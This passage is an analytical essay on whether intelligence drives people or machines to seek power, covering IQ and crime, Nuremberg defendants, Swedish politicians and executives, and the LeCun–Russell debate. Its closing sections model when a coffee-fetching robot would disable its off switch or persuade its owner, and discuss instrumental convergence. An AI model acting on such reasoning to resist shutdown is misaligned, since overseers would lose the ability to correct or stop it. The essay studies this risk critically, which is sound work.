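Cooperation can benefit other people whatever the motive. Proto and colleagues estimate that a player with a given intelligence test score earned about 3 fewer points per round in a low-scoring group than in a mixed one. Even someone who cares only about money may therefore prefer an intelligent partner, because that partner is more likely to notice that cheating would be a mistake.

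Intelligent players can also become less cooperative when they learn how intelligent their partners are. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) used the same prisoner's dilemma, but some players saw their partner's approximate test score. Players who learned that they had the higher score were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to start by cooperating. This reduced their partners' earnings in the opening round by about 2.3 points, without significantly increasing their own. Lambrecht and colleagues think the higher scorers trusted their partners less because they expected them to make mistakes.

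The same study included a game in which two players have to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. When players knew they had the higher score, they pushed harder for their own preference. When the researchers cut the less favoured player's payoff from 25 points to 12, the higher scorers gave way instead, possibly because they expected more resistance. In both games, they seem to have adjusted to what they thought their partners would do, with no sign that they cared more about their partners.

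### Do intelligent people want different things?

The lower crime rate among intelligent people has several possible explanations, and most of them don't involve final goals.

One possible explanation for the link between lower intelligence and crime is that intelligent criminals are convicted less often. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that this accounts for part of the link, because less able offenders may be easier to identify and do worse under interrogation. A reader of Thompson's article who claimed a high IQ wrote that the police had caught him committing crimes several times, but that he or his expensive lawyer had usually talked his way out of it and he had no convictions.

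This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the more and less able Finns had offended equally often, the less able offenders would have had to be 3.6 times as likely to be convicted of a felony. Studies that ask people about their own crimes also find a link with intelligence, although intelligent people may be better at lying to researchers too. Stewart-Williams concludes in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that intelligent people appear less often in crime statistics mainly because they commit fewer crimes. But this conclusion is most secure for assaults and robberies. Fraud is easier to hide and takes more skill, so conviction records could miss much of the harm that able people do.

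Another explanation, which Stewart-Williams suggests, is that intelligent people have more self-control and are better at weighing long-term consequences. Both traits would reduce crime even among completely selfish people. A man who wants to punch a stranger in a bar, for example, may walk away because he realizes he could be arrested, even if he doesn't care about the stranger.

He also suggests that intelligent people have better alternatives to crime. A well-paid accountant has little reason to rob a petrol station, even one who would happily do it if he were poor and sure of escaping. His final goal, a comfortable life, could be the same as the robber's.

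Education is harder to classify because good marks change people's incentives by leading to better jobs, but school might also teach children to care about people they would otherwise have ignored. Some studies find a weaker link between IQ and crime after adjusting for school performance, which suggests that school is part of the explanation. Frisell and colleagues warn against relying on this inference, because something else could cause both bad marks and crime. Even if school matters, these studies don't show whether it changes pupils' values or their prospects.

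The remaining possibility is that intelligent people care more about others. Thompson mentions research suggesting that they are more dependable and conscientious, and infers that they are more likely to think about the moral consequences of what they do. That is a large step, because people can also be conscientious about doing harmful things. In the experiments by Proto and colleagues, groups of highly conscientious people cooperated less, apparently because they were cautious and didn't want to risk being the one who got 12 points.

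The best test would be to see what people do when harming someone is profitable, safe and legal. Conviction records can't show this, because they cover only detected illegal acts. The game experiments come closer, and they provide no evidence that more intelligent players cared more about their partners. But the participants were students playing anonymously for about £20, and a modest difference in concern could have gone unnoticed. Intelligence probably reduces ordinary crime mainly by changing how people pursue their goals, though it may also have some effect on the goals themselves.

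### The Nuremberg defendants

Some highly intelligent people do enormous harm, despite the average trend. The most famous example with recorded IQ scores is the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg. According to The Vintage News (2016), the defendants took a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, then one of the most widely used IQ tests, as part of an assessment of their fitness to stand trial. The 21 men averaged 128, and 12 of them scored 128 or above, a range that the test's designers classed as "very superior" and that only about 2.2% of people reached.

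Famous Trials, a website of trial records, lists each man's score beside the charges against him. Many of the crimes required professional skill. Wilhelm Frick (124), a lawyer, drafted and administered laws that persecuted Jews and abolished opposition parties. Walther Funk (124), the economics minister, arranged for the central bank to accept gold from the SS, including gold teeth taken from people murdered in concentration camps, and told his subordinates not to ask about it. Albert Speer (128), an architect, distributed slave workers among arms factories. Arthur Seyss-Inquart (141) ran the occupation of the Netherlands and worked with the SS to have opponents shot or sent to camps.

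Criminal convictions would be a poor measure of this kind of harm, since men such as Frick wrote the laws. The defendants' motives also differed. Julius Streicher, who had the lowest score (106), used his newspaper to call for the annihilation of the Jews, which is plainly malice. Funk's conduct looks more like indifference. He told an interviewer that the laws he had signed to seize Jewish property made him "morally guilty". He was on trial for his life and had reasons to appear remorseful, but he evidently knew what other people would condemn.

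The scores refute the idea that a high IQ prevents people from taking part in mass murder, but they don't show that intelligent people are more likely to do so. The defendants were ministers, admirals and bankers, and people who reach such positions would probably score well above average in any country. To find out whether intelligence made these men more dangerous, we would have to compare them with officials of similar rank who refused to take part. The sample also leaves out several of the worst offenders. Hermann Göring (138) complained that the "real conspirators" were Hitler, Himmler, Bormann and Goebbels, none of whom was in the dock.

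Within the group, the higher scorers received lighter sentences, if anything. The three men acquitted averaged 136, the seven sent to prison averaged 128, and the eleven sentenced to death averaged 126. Hjalmar Schacht, who had the highest score (143), was acquitted, and the three lowest scorers were hanged. This is weak evidence that the more intelligent men did less harm, because some of them held jobs less involved in killing, some may have defended themselves better, and 21 people are too few to establish much.

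### Rarer harm, but more of it

Intelligence can make people less likely to harm others and still increase the total harm done. Suppose that 36 out of 1,000 less intelligent men each seriously injure one person, but only 10 out of 1,000 more intelligent men do. If one of those 10 instead becomes a minister and has 10,000 people killed, the more intelligent group still has far fewer offenders, but it has 10,009 victims to the other group's 36.

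These numbers are invented, but the way such a man might get into office is familiar. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines people who tend to "disvalue (or to fail to value)" the well-being of others, which includes both malice and indifference. It argues that such people, at least outside prison, are plausibly more motivated than others to seek power and better able to gain and keep it. They often hide their worst traits, and some are charming at first.

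Callous people also tend to be impulsive. The essay describes this as somewhat reassuring, because impulsive people are bad at gaining and holding power. But if intelligence brings self-control and foresight, as the explanations of the crime figures suggest, the same traits that keep most intelligent people out of court would let an intelligent, callous person wait years for an opportunity. Frisell and colleagues mention some clinical studies in which more intelligent psychopaths appeared to be more violent, the reverse of the pattern in the general population.

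Intelligence also helps a person get others to do harm. A dictator needs officials and soldiers, and has to know what will persuade them. *Nuremberg Diary* (Gilbert, 1947) records Göring explaining one method to the prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert during the trial. Göring said that leaders can always get people to support a war by telling them they are under attack and denouncing pacifists as unpatriotic. When Gilbert objected that people in a democracy have a say in the matter, Göring replied that the method worked the same way in any country.

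Moral conviction doesn't necessarily stop people from harming others. The essay on malevolence suggests that Stalin probably had strong malevolent traits but also sincerely believed in communism, for which he repeatedly risked prison. A leader's sincere belief in a cause may make people more willing to follow him and less likely to recognise his cruelty.

The evidence for this account is much thinner than the evidence on crime. The essay describes itself as a starting point and reports almost no known published research on malevolent traits in connection with long-term risks. It doubts that people would stop a malevolent leader who was also competent and intelligent, but it bases this on personal experience and well-known historical cases. Those cases are a biased sample, because history books contain little about cruel and clever people who were stopped early.

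In one questionnaire study that the essay cites, more than 16% of over 37,000 people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering themselves. Very few of them will ever be able to hurt more than a handful of people. A high IQ might improve their chances, but a powerful position matters far more. Fritz Sauckel, who had an IQ of 118, which roughly one person in nine exceeds, ran the Nazi forced-labour programme that deported five million people.

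## Do the most intelligent people seek or hold power?

A cruel person can do far more harm in high office than out of it, so it matters whether intelligent people are more likely than others to want power or get it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, says that intelligence has nothing to do with wanting to dominate, and his best-known example is Einstein.

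### LeCun's argument

In October 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that intelligence and the desire to dominate don't go together even in humans, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). He argued that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Einstein and his fellow scientists would have had wealth and power, but they had neither.

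LeCun expanded on this in a January 2024 interview with TIME, where he called it a fallacy to think that a system wants to take control because it is intelligent. He said that the smartest people do not want to dominate others, and that the leaders in international politics are not the smartest people. He described himself as one of many good problem-solvers who do not want to be anyone's boss. The interviewer objected that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun replied that this urge "is not correlated with intelligence at all", and the interviewer answered that it is correlated with domination.

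Yann LeCun, executive chairman of AMI Labs and formerly at Meta, said at a conference in India that people expect a superintelligent machine to dominate because humans are the only intelligent creatures they know (ThePrint, *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026). In his view, humans want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and machines would want to only if people built that desire into them.

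The remark about Einstein leaves some steps unstated. In full, the argument is roughly this:

1. If intelligence brought a desire to dominate, the most intelligent people would want to dominate others.
2. If they wanted to dominate others, they would have become rich and powerful.
3. Einstein and other great scientists were neither rich nor powerful.
4. So intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate.

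The weak point in LeCun's argument is its assumption that brilliant people who wanted power would get it. If this is false, Einstein's lack of power is poor evidence that he didn't want it, because a brilliant man can want power and fail to get it because he lacks charm or connections. If it is true, a brilliant machine that wanted power would presumably get it too, which is a reason to worry about AI. LeCun would do better to drop the assumption and rely on what scientists have said and done when they had a chance to gain power.

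He also claims both that the smartest people do not want to dominate others and that this desire is uncorrelated with intelligence. These claims conflict, because the first implies that the desire becomes rarer at the top of the range, while the second would lead us to expect it to be about as common among geniuses as among everyone else. In a country where one person in 20 badly wanted to dominate others, roughly one genius in 20 would too.

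### Wanting power, trying for it and getting it

Most people who hold power wanted it, tried for it and succeeded. Intelligence could affect wanting, trying and succeeding differently. Suppose that 10% of ordinary people want high office, half of those try for it, and one in 1,000 of those who try succeeds. Then 5 in every 100,000 ordinary people hold high office. Suppose that 10% of very intelligent people want it too, but only a quarter of those try, because they have better-paid alternatives, and one in 100 of those who try succeeds. Then 25 in every 100,000 very intelligent people hold high office. In this example, very intelligent people are five times as likely to hold high office, although they are no more likely to want it and less likely to try for it.

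We therefore can't learn how many clever people want to hold office by counting the clever people in office. Some people also gain power without competing for it, such as an heir who takes over the family firm.

The TIME interviewer's objection is about who gains power. If wanting power makes people more likely to get it, people in power will want it more than average, even if the desire is unrelated to intelligence. This doesn't refute LeCun's claim about intelligence, but it means we can't infer the motives of the clever people in charge from the modesty of most clever people.

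### Einstein and von Neumann

Einstein had more influence than LeCun's remark suggests. Gizmodo pointed out that he was a worldwide celebrity in his lifetime, and he used his fame for political ends. In August 1939 he signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be working on them. In response, Roosevelt set up a committee, which had little money at first. The full-scale bomb project began more than two years later, and Einstein was left out of it because the army considered him a security risk.

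Einstein campaigned for political causes for most of his adult life. He opposed the First World War while living in Berlin, spoke out against racial segregation in the United States, and after 1945 called for a world government that could control nuclear weapons. In 1952 the Israeli government offered him the presidency. He declined, saying he lacked the aptitude and experience to deal with people and carry out official duties.

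Einstein's refusal is much better evidence of what he wanted than his lack of riches is. It isn't perfect evidence, because the presidency was largely ceremonial and he was 73, so he wasn't giving up much power. But his life as a whole fits the view that he had no wish to control people. He did seek influence over particular outcomes when he thought they were important enough, such as whether Germany would be the only country with an atomic bomb.

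John von Neumann, a mathematician at the same institute in Princeton, chose differently. He made major contributions to quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design, and colleagues who knew both men often described him as the quicker thinker. He helped design the plutonium bomb and advised on which Japanese cities to target. In the 1950s he chaired a committee that urged the United States to speed up work on long-range nuclear missiles. President Eisenhower then appointed him to the five-member Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the production of the country's nuclear weapons. He served from 1955 until his death in 1957.

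Von Neumann, whose mind was comparable to Einstein's, accepted high office, but his career doesn't show that he enjoyed controlling people. He was strongly anti-communist and interested in the technical problems, and either could explain why he took the job.

Einstein is a counterexample to the claim that great intelligence always brings a wish to dominate, and von Neumann to the claim that great intellects never hold power. But single cases are almost useless for estimating how common either type is, because so few people hold power. Around the year 2000, Sweden had 349 members of parliament and about 7 million adults. If intelligence had made no difference, about one adult in 20,000 would have been a member at any level of intelligence. If every member had come from the most intelligent 4% of adults, a group of 280,000 people, still only about one in 800 of that group would have been a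 member. In both cases, a randomly chosen clever Swede would almost certainly have been outside parliament, so finding one outside parliament is hardly any evidence of which case is real.

LeCun's choice of examples makes this worse, because people who are famous for physics have mostly spent their lives on physics. Someone equally able who went into politics at 25 would be known as a politician, and few people would think of them as an example of genius.

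### Politicians and chief executives

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked Swedish election records to the tests that the army gave nearly all men born between 1951 and 1980. On the army's 1-to-9 scale of cognitive ability, the average man scored 5.1. Average scores rose with political rank. Men who stood for a local council and lost averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. In IQ terms, mayors were about 10 points above the average man and members of parliament about 13.

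Councillors outscored the population, although some economic theories predict that politics attracts less able people because able people give up better careers to enter it. Councillors also outscored their own siblings, by 70% of their lead over the population, so family background is not the main explanation.

LeCun is right, though, that leaders are not the most intelligent people. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with other professions in 2011, using the cognitive score and a separate leadership score from an interview with an army psychologist.

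| Men in Sweden, 2011 | Average cognitive score | Average leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, firms with 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Doctors scored one point higher than members of parliament in cognitive ability, and economists scored 0.6 points higher. Dal Bó and colleagues say that academics are smart but lack leadership, though the economists' leadership score was above the population average of 5.3.

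Many of these politicians probably had little interest in dominating anyone. Almost all Swedish councillors do the job in their spare time for little pay, and earlier research suggests that people enter politics in Sweden mainly because they care about policy or enjoy the company of others who do.

Finland provides a better test of motives, because its army measures how much recruits want to lead as well as their cognitive ability. In *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues matched these test results to candidates in local elections from 1996 to 2017. Candidates scored above the male population on all three cognitive tests, and the winners scored higher still. When the researchers held the other traits constant, leadership motivation and dutifulness (following social norms) best predicted standing for election. Among candidates,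 energy and dutifulness were particularly important for winning.

The TIME interviewer was therefore partly right, since people who want to lead are more likely to put themselves forward. But people who follow the rules are also more likely to do so. Councils that gained more members with high leadership motivation later had healthier finances. The wish to lead that the Finnish army measures seems to be quite different from a wish to dominate other people.

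Business shows a similar pattern. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer's *Are CEOs born leaders?* used the Swedish army's tests of 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, with assets of at least $1.3 billion, was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Seventeen per cent of these executives were in the top 4% of the population, so a man in that top group was about four times as likely as the average man to run a large company.

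The psychologists' interview predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive test did. More than 100 times as many men in corporate management had a better combination of cognitive score, interview score and height than the median large-company chief executive but did not run a large company during those seven years. Adams and colleagues conclude that these traits appear "necessary but not sufficient". Very high intelligence was not necessary, though, because half of the large-company chief executives were outside the top 17%. Members of a founding family who took over the firm scored lower than other chief executives, which suggests that heirs need less ability to get the job.

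According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues have suggested that many of the smartest people don't want to be chief executives because the pay doesn't make up for the pressure and uncertainty. That may be true, but the figures can be explained without it, because there are so few large companies that most clever people would have to do something else even if they all wanted to run one. People who turn down a stressful job may also still want power. A doctor who would hate to run a bank, for example, may enjoy being in charge of a hospital ward.

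Studies of leadership in general find a modest link with intelligence. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many of them, or 0.21 without that correction. Even the higher figure would account for only about 7% of the variation in leadership. The link was stronger when researchers measured intelligence by other people's impressions rather than a written test. Looking clever may help people to lead, or people may assume that leaders are clever.

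### Can a leader be too clever?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that a leader can be too intelligent for the group. People accept a leader who solves problems better than they do, and anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. But people accept a leader only if they can follow what the leader says.

Simonton turned this into a calculation, which Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) describe in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* It assumes that IQs in the group follow a bell curve and that people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation, or 15 points, more intelligent than they are. The leader's potential influence is the share of the group who are less intelligent but can still follow, minus the share who are more intelligent. For a group with an average IQ of 100, the formula gives these results:

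| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent but able to follow | More intelligent | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | -16 |
| 118 | 31% | 12% | +19 |
| 130 | 14% | 2% | +11 |
| 145 | 2% | 0.1% | +2 |

The difference is greatest at about 118. A leader's suitability depends on the gap between their IQ and the group's average, so someone with an IQ of 145 would be poorly suited to leading an average group but close to ideal for one that averaged 127. On this theory, Einstein might have struggled to lead a country but done well leading a physics department, if intelligence were all that mattered.

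Antonakis and colleagues tested the idea on middle managers, mostly in multinational companies. The managers took a 12-minute intelligence test, and about eight people who worked with each of them, mainly subordinates, rated their leadership. The researchers estimated the subordinates' average IQ at about 106 and predicted that the highest-rated managers would have IQs of about 124. Ratings actually peaked at an IQ of about 120, and managers with higher IQs were rated lower on most measures of good leadership. Those managers did not get significantly worse ratings for bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, although the theory implied they would.

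The evidence for the decline is thin. Only 171 managers had complete data, and their average IQ was about 111. If their scores followed a bell curve, about 14 of them would have had IQs above 128. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which must fall after its peak, so ratings that merely levelled off could look like a decline.

People's ratings of a leader can differ from the leader's power or performance. Antonakis and colleagues mention research on American presidents in which the brightest performed better in office but had won by the narrowest margins. Among Swedish chief executives, Adams and colleagues found that pay and company size rose steadily with the traits they measured, with no sign of a peak. But the Swedish army gave its top cognitive score to everyone with an IQ above about 126, so the data can't show whether exceptionally intelligent executives do worse than very intelligent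 ones.

### Do intelligent people want power more?

LeCun's claim about correlation is about what people want, so the obvious test would be to give a large sample of people an intelligence test and a good measure of the desire to dominate. The Finnish army's tests come closest to this on a large scale.

Jokela, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2017), in *Secular rise in economically valuable personality traits*, analysed the test results of 419,523 Finnish men born between 1962 and 1976. The personality test measured eight traits, including leadership motivation, self-confidence and sociability. A combined personality factor correlated at 0.41 with a combined cognitive factor. More able men therefore tended to have more of the traits that went with higher earnings later in life, which included leadership motivation. However, the correlation for leadership motivation alone could be quite different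 from this combined figure.

Leadership motivation was also about 0.6 standard deviations higher in the youngest men than in the oldest, while cognitive test scores were 0.2 to 0.6 higher. This is weak evidence that one affects the other, because better-educated parents could have raised both. Changes in family background, mostly in parents' education, accounted for about a third of the overall rise in personality scores and nearly two-thirds of the rise in cognitive scores.

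A bigger problem is that wanting to lead is different from wanting to dominate. When the researchers compared the army's test with a standard personality questionnaire, they found that it did not capture agreeableness. It therefore might not distinguish a man who wants to run a youth club because he likes children from one who wants to run it because he likes giving orders.

Research on unpleasant personality traits is closer to what LeCun has in mind. IQ is almost unrelated to Machiavellianism, but it correlates at 0.15 with boldness, which includes social dominance. If the figure for boldness is right and both traits follow a bell curve, about 62% of people with an IQ of 130 are bolder than average. LeCun is probably about right if he means that clever people are no more ruthless than others, but the limited evidence is slightly against him if he means that they are no keener to be in charge.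 We can't learn much from any of these studies about people as intelligent as Einstein, because every sample includes too few of them.

### Patel on authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Patel (2026) gives a different explanation for why the cleverest people are not in charge. When someone asked him what intelligence was, he said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel says that by that standard, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

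The definition can survive this objection because it concerns how well someone would do in many different environments. Stalin's success in one environment, with a party and a secret police to carry out his orders, doesn't measure that. To compare two people's intelligence by their results, we would have to give them the same resources and see who achieved more.

But Patel's main point doesn't depend on the definition. He thinks people gain power mostly by having the authority and trust to get many others to work with them. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government as legitimate, not because he can outthink everyone else. Patel believes that games such as Go have misled people about this, because their rules reward strategic reasoning and leave out nearly everything else. He suggests that abstract reasoning may be less closely related to extreme power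 than height is. In Sweden, cognitive ability predicted who became a chief executive better than height did, but running a company is very different from holding the kind of power Stalin had.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave. Yet Britain had many people like him in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Patel thinks they helped it build a global empire. He draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well it does. Jones attributes the national link to people in smarter societies saving more and cooperating better.

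Trevithick is also a good counterexample to LeCun's assumption that brilliant people who want to be rich will succeed. He spent about ten years in South America, largely on mining ventures, and came home with almost nothing. The evidence about countries is less convincing. Rich countries can feed and school their children better, which raises test scores, so some of the link probably runs from wealth to intelligence. Britain also had plenty of coal and a powerful navy.

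Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives. But he thinks that training AI systems on tasks such as coding makes them smarter without making them much more powerful. He expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary competition, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

One reader replied that even if extreme power doesn't go to the most intelligent people, intelligence can still contribute strongly to gaining it, alongside charisma, desire for power and willingness to take risks. Another asked whether Trump would be more effective with 10 extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The Swedish studies support these readers, because politicians and chief executives are well above average in intelligence and also do well in an interview that rewards initiative and emotional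 stability. Another reply, posted with a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, was that an AI could run as thousands of cooperating copies, which no politician can do.

Intelligence can also help people win the trust that Patel thinks matters more. Szilard saw the danger of a uranium bomb before Einstein did and drafted most of the letter to Roosevelt, but he was little known outside physics and needed a famous signature. Einstein could provide one because his work in physics had made him famous.

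## Could an AI with no wish to dominate still seek power?

LeCun's remark about Einstein concerns human motives. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued more generally that machines would not want to dominate us.

### Horns, elephants and orangutans

Zador and LeCun think we confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because of our own history. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence was key to social dominance and helped individuals reproduce. But intelligence doesn't produce the drive, "any more than horns do". It gives an animal the means to reach its goals, while the goals come from instincts that evolved through natural selection. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun conclude that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals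 people give it. They expect harm from AI weapons and lost jobs, but not from machines that decide to take over.

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015), a founder of evolutionary psychology, complained that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto AIs. But he based his reassurance partly on the limits of the AIs of the time, which had only trivial motives and could take few actions, such as running refineries. He thought it would be "insane" to turn them into motivated agents that could act on the world. Developers have since moved in that direction. Tarsney describes systems in which a language model plans how to achieve a user's objective and the system then carries out the plan.

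Zador and LeCun use animals to show that intelligence can exist without dominance. They say female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and cooperate closely but have no clear dominance hierarchy and no matriarch in charge. Field research supports their claim about hierarchy. Females belong to clans, but a clan's members are usually spread across several groups, which can change within hours, according to *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour* (2023). *Strategies of protected area use by Asian elephants* (2022) cites earlier work on the same elephants which found that this splitting and merging makes a hierarchy harder to enforce. The females still compete, and the 2023 study examines contests within and between their clans.

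Researchers disagree about whether matriarchs lead wild Asian elephants. *Social Interactions in Two Groups of Zoo-Housed Adult Female Asian Elephants* (2018) says they live in small, stable groups led by a matriarch, usually the oldest female. But this is a background remark in a study of zoo animals, so the field studies probably deserve more weight. *Ovarian cycle activity varies with respect to age and social status* (2013) explains that in African elephants the largest and eldest female usually does lead the family, and that she matters because she knows where to find resources and coordinates the group's defence. Leading in this way is different from wanting to control others. Asian and African elephants are close relatives, so differences in their social organisation probably have little to do with intelligence. *The dynamics of social networks among female Asian elephants* (2011)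 looks for the explanation in ecological conditions.

Orangutans are a weaker example. Zador and LeCun state without argument that the females do not seek dominance, and they say that males sometimes fight over females. Orangutans also spend most of their lives alone, so they have few others to dominate. To find out whether they lack the wish to dominate, we would have to see how they behave when food or mates bring them together.

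From examples like these, Zador and LeCun suggest that seeking dominance is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence. Comparing the sexes within a species is a sensible test, because males and females are probably about equally intelligent. But the sexes differ in other ways, including what they can gain by winning. Zador and LeCun themselves say that male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. These comparisons are fairly good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't bring a drive to dominate, but they don't show what an intelligent agent would do if it could gain something from power.

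### Reasons without drives

The premise that intelligence supplies means, not goals, is very close to the orthogonality thesis, so both sides agree that a very intelligent machine need not have domination as a final goal. They disagree about whether it would seek power for some other reason.

Zador and LeCun's argument from evolution doesn't rule out an AI that seeks power without wishing to dominate. People file tax returns without a drive to do so, and a machine with no survival instinct might try to keep running because it has a job to finish.

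Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalizes this point. He lists five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping its goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney thinks many or all of these can count as ways of seeking power.

Bostrom himself sets limits on the thesis. One is that more intelligence may not be worth the time and effort it takes to acquire, for instance if an agent already has reliable expert advisers. Some animals even give up intelligence they no longer need. A young sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain. New technology also takes effort, since the agent has to learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has.

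The value of resources depends on what the available technology can do with them. A medieval king would have gained almost nothing from owning a uranium mine. But Bostrom thinks an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, including more computers and better defences. It could also collect resources with very little effort, by launching one spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could have reason to gather resources from far beyond it, to protect the planet and calculate how best to use it.

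Rivals complicate the argument. If others already hold the resources, a latecomer may have no chance to expand. Bostrom says we do not fully understand the strategic questions facing an agent that isn't sure whether it has powerful rivals. He makes his strongest predictions about a "singleton", which here means a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals or opposition. Those predictions don't automatically apply to a machine that shares the world with many others of similar ability.

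### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown, because it can't make money when it is off. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, then gave a simpler example.

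Russell's robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk from the human, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what this depends on. To keep it simple, suppose the robot can only disable its own off switch, and getting the coffee is worth 1 to it. Four quantities matter:

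- p is the chance that somebody switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, if it leaves the switch alone.
- c is the cost of disabling the switch, such as the time it takes.
- q is the added chance of failure because people retaliate.
- s is a penalty for disabling the switch that the designers have written into the robot's objective.

The robot's expected value is 1 − p if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − c − q − s if it disables it. It therefore disables the switch when p > c + q + s.

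| Illustration | p | c | q | s | c + q + s | Does it disable the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's assumptions | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| People are likely to retaliate | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.051 | No |
| The robot is better at avoiding retaliation | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.003 | Yes |
| The designers add a penalty | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.503 | No |
| The owner is reaching for the switch | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.503 | Yes |

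Russell called his conclusion "a simple mathematical observation", and he was right. If c, q and s are all zero, any risk of being switched off is enough to make the machine act against us. This answers the claim that a machine would do so only if it had a drive to dominate or survive. The other debaters mostly disputed whether the real quantities would be anything like Russell's.

**Will the robot still have anything to protect?** LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself and we can turn it off. In the calculation, the robot then loses nothing by being switched off. He is right about a task with a clear end, but Olds's stock trader never finishes. Bostrom adds that even an agent that only wanted to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check that it had made 32. This depends on there being no penalty for checking. If the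 coffee robot thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that the cup didn't arrive, staying on to check is worth at most 0.0001 if delivery is worth 1, so a penalty of 0.001 would be enough to stop it.

**Would people retaliate?** Zador questioned whether attacking humans would be the robot's best plan, since they might fight back or build "protector robots". In effect, he was arguing that q is large. LeCun agreed, saying that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person. He also claimed that a machine designed specifically to neutralise a rogue one would always win if both had similar computing power.

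Zador added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared killing people for coffee to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not natural. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was also an outcome he wanted to avoid. The force field removes the violence, but it also makes q very small, and the robot still escapes human control.

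Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought Russell was worried that defensive robots would have weapons and could themselves have the wrong goals. LeCun said these robots would be more like police whose jurisdiction covered only AI systems. Retaliation might well restrain a robot that people could overpower. But it would be less likely to work if machines became better at avoiding or surviving it, so it offers the least protection against the most capable ones.

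**Would designers include a penalty?** LeCun mainly argued that they would. He said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared safeguards to car brakes, which manufacturers fit because cars would cause deaths without them. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi similarly said that designers would make sure the robot understood that coffee is not worth a human life.

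A large enough penalty does work in the calculation. If s is at least 1, the robot never disables the switch, because p can't be more than 1. But the penalty has to grow with the value of the job. Suppose the job is worth 1,000 coffees, with p at 0.01, q at 0.002, c at 0.001 and a penalty of 1. The robot would now lose 10 on average (0.01 × 1,000) if it left the switch alone, but only about 3 (0.002 × 1,000 + 0.001 + 1) if it disabled it, so the penalty that was enough for one coffee is now too small.

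The penalty also has to cover every way of avoiding a switch-off. A penalty for cutting the wire would not stop the robot from persuading its owner to go home early. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to add one by one, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

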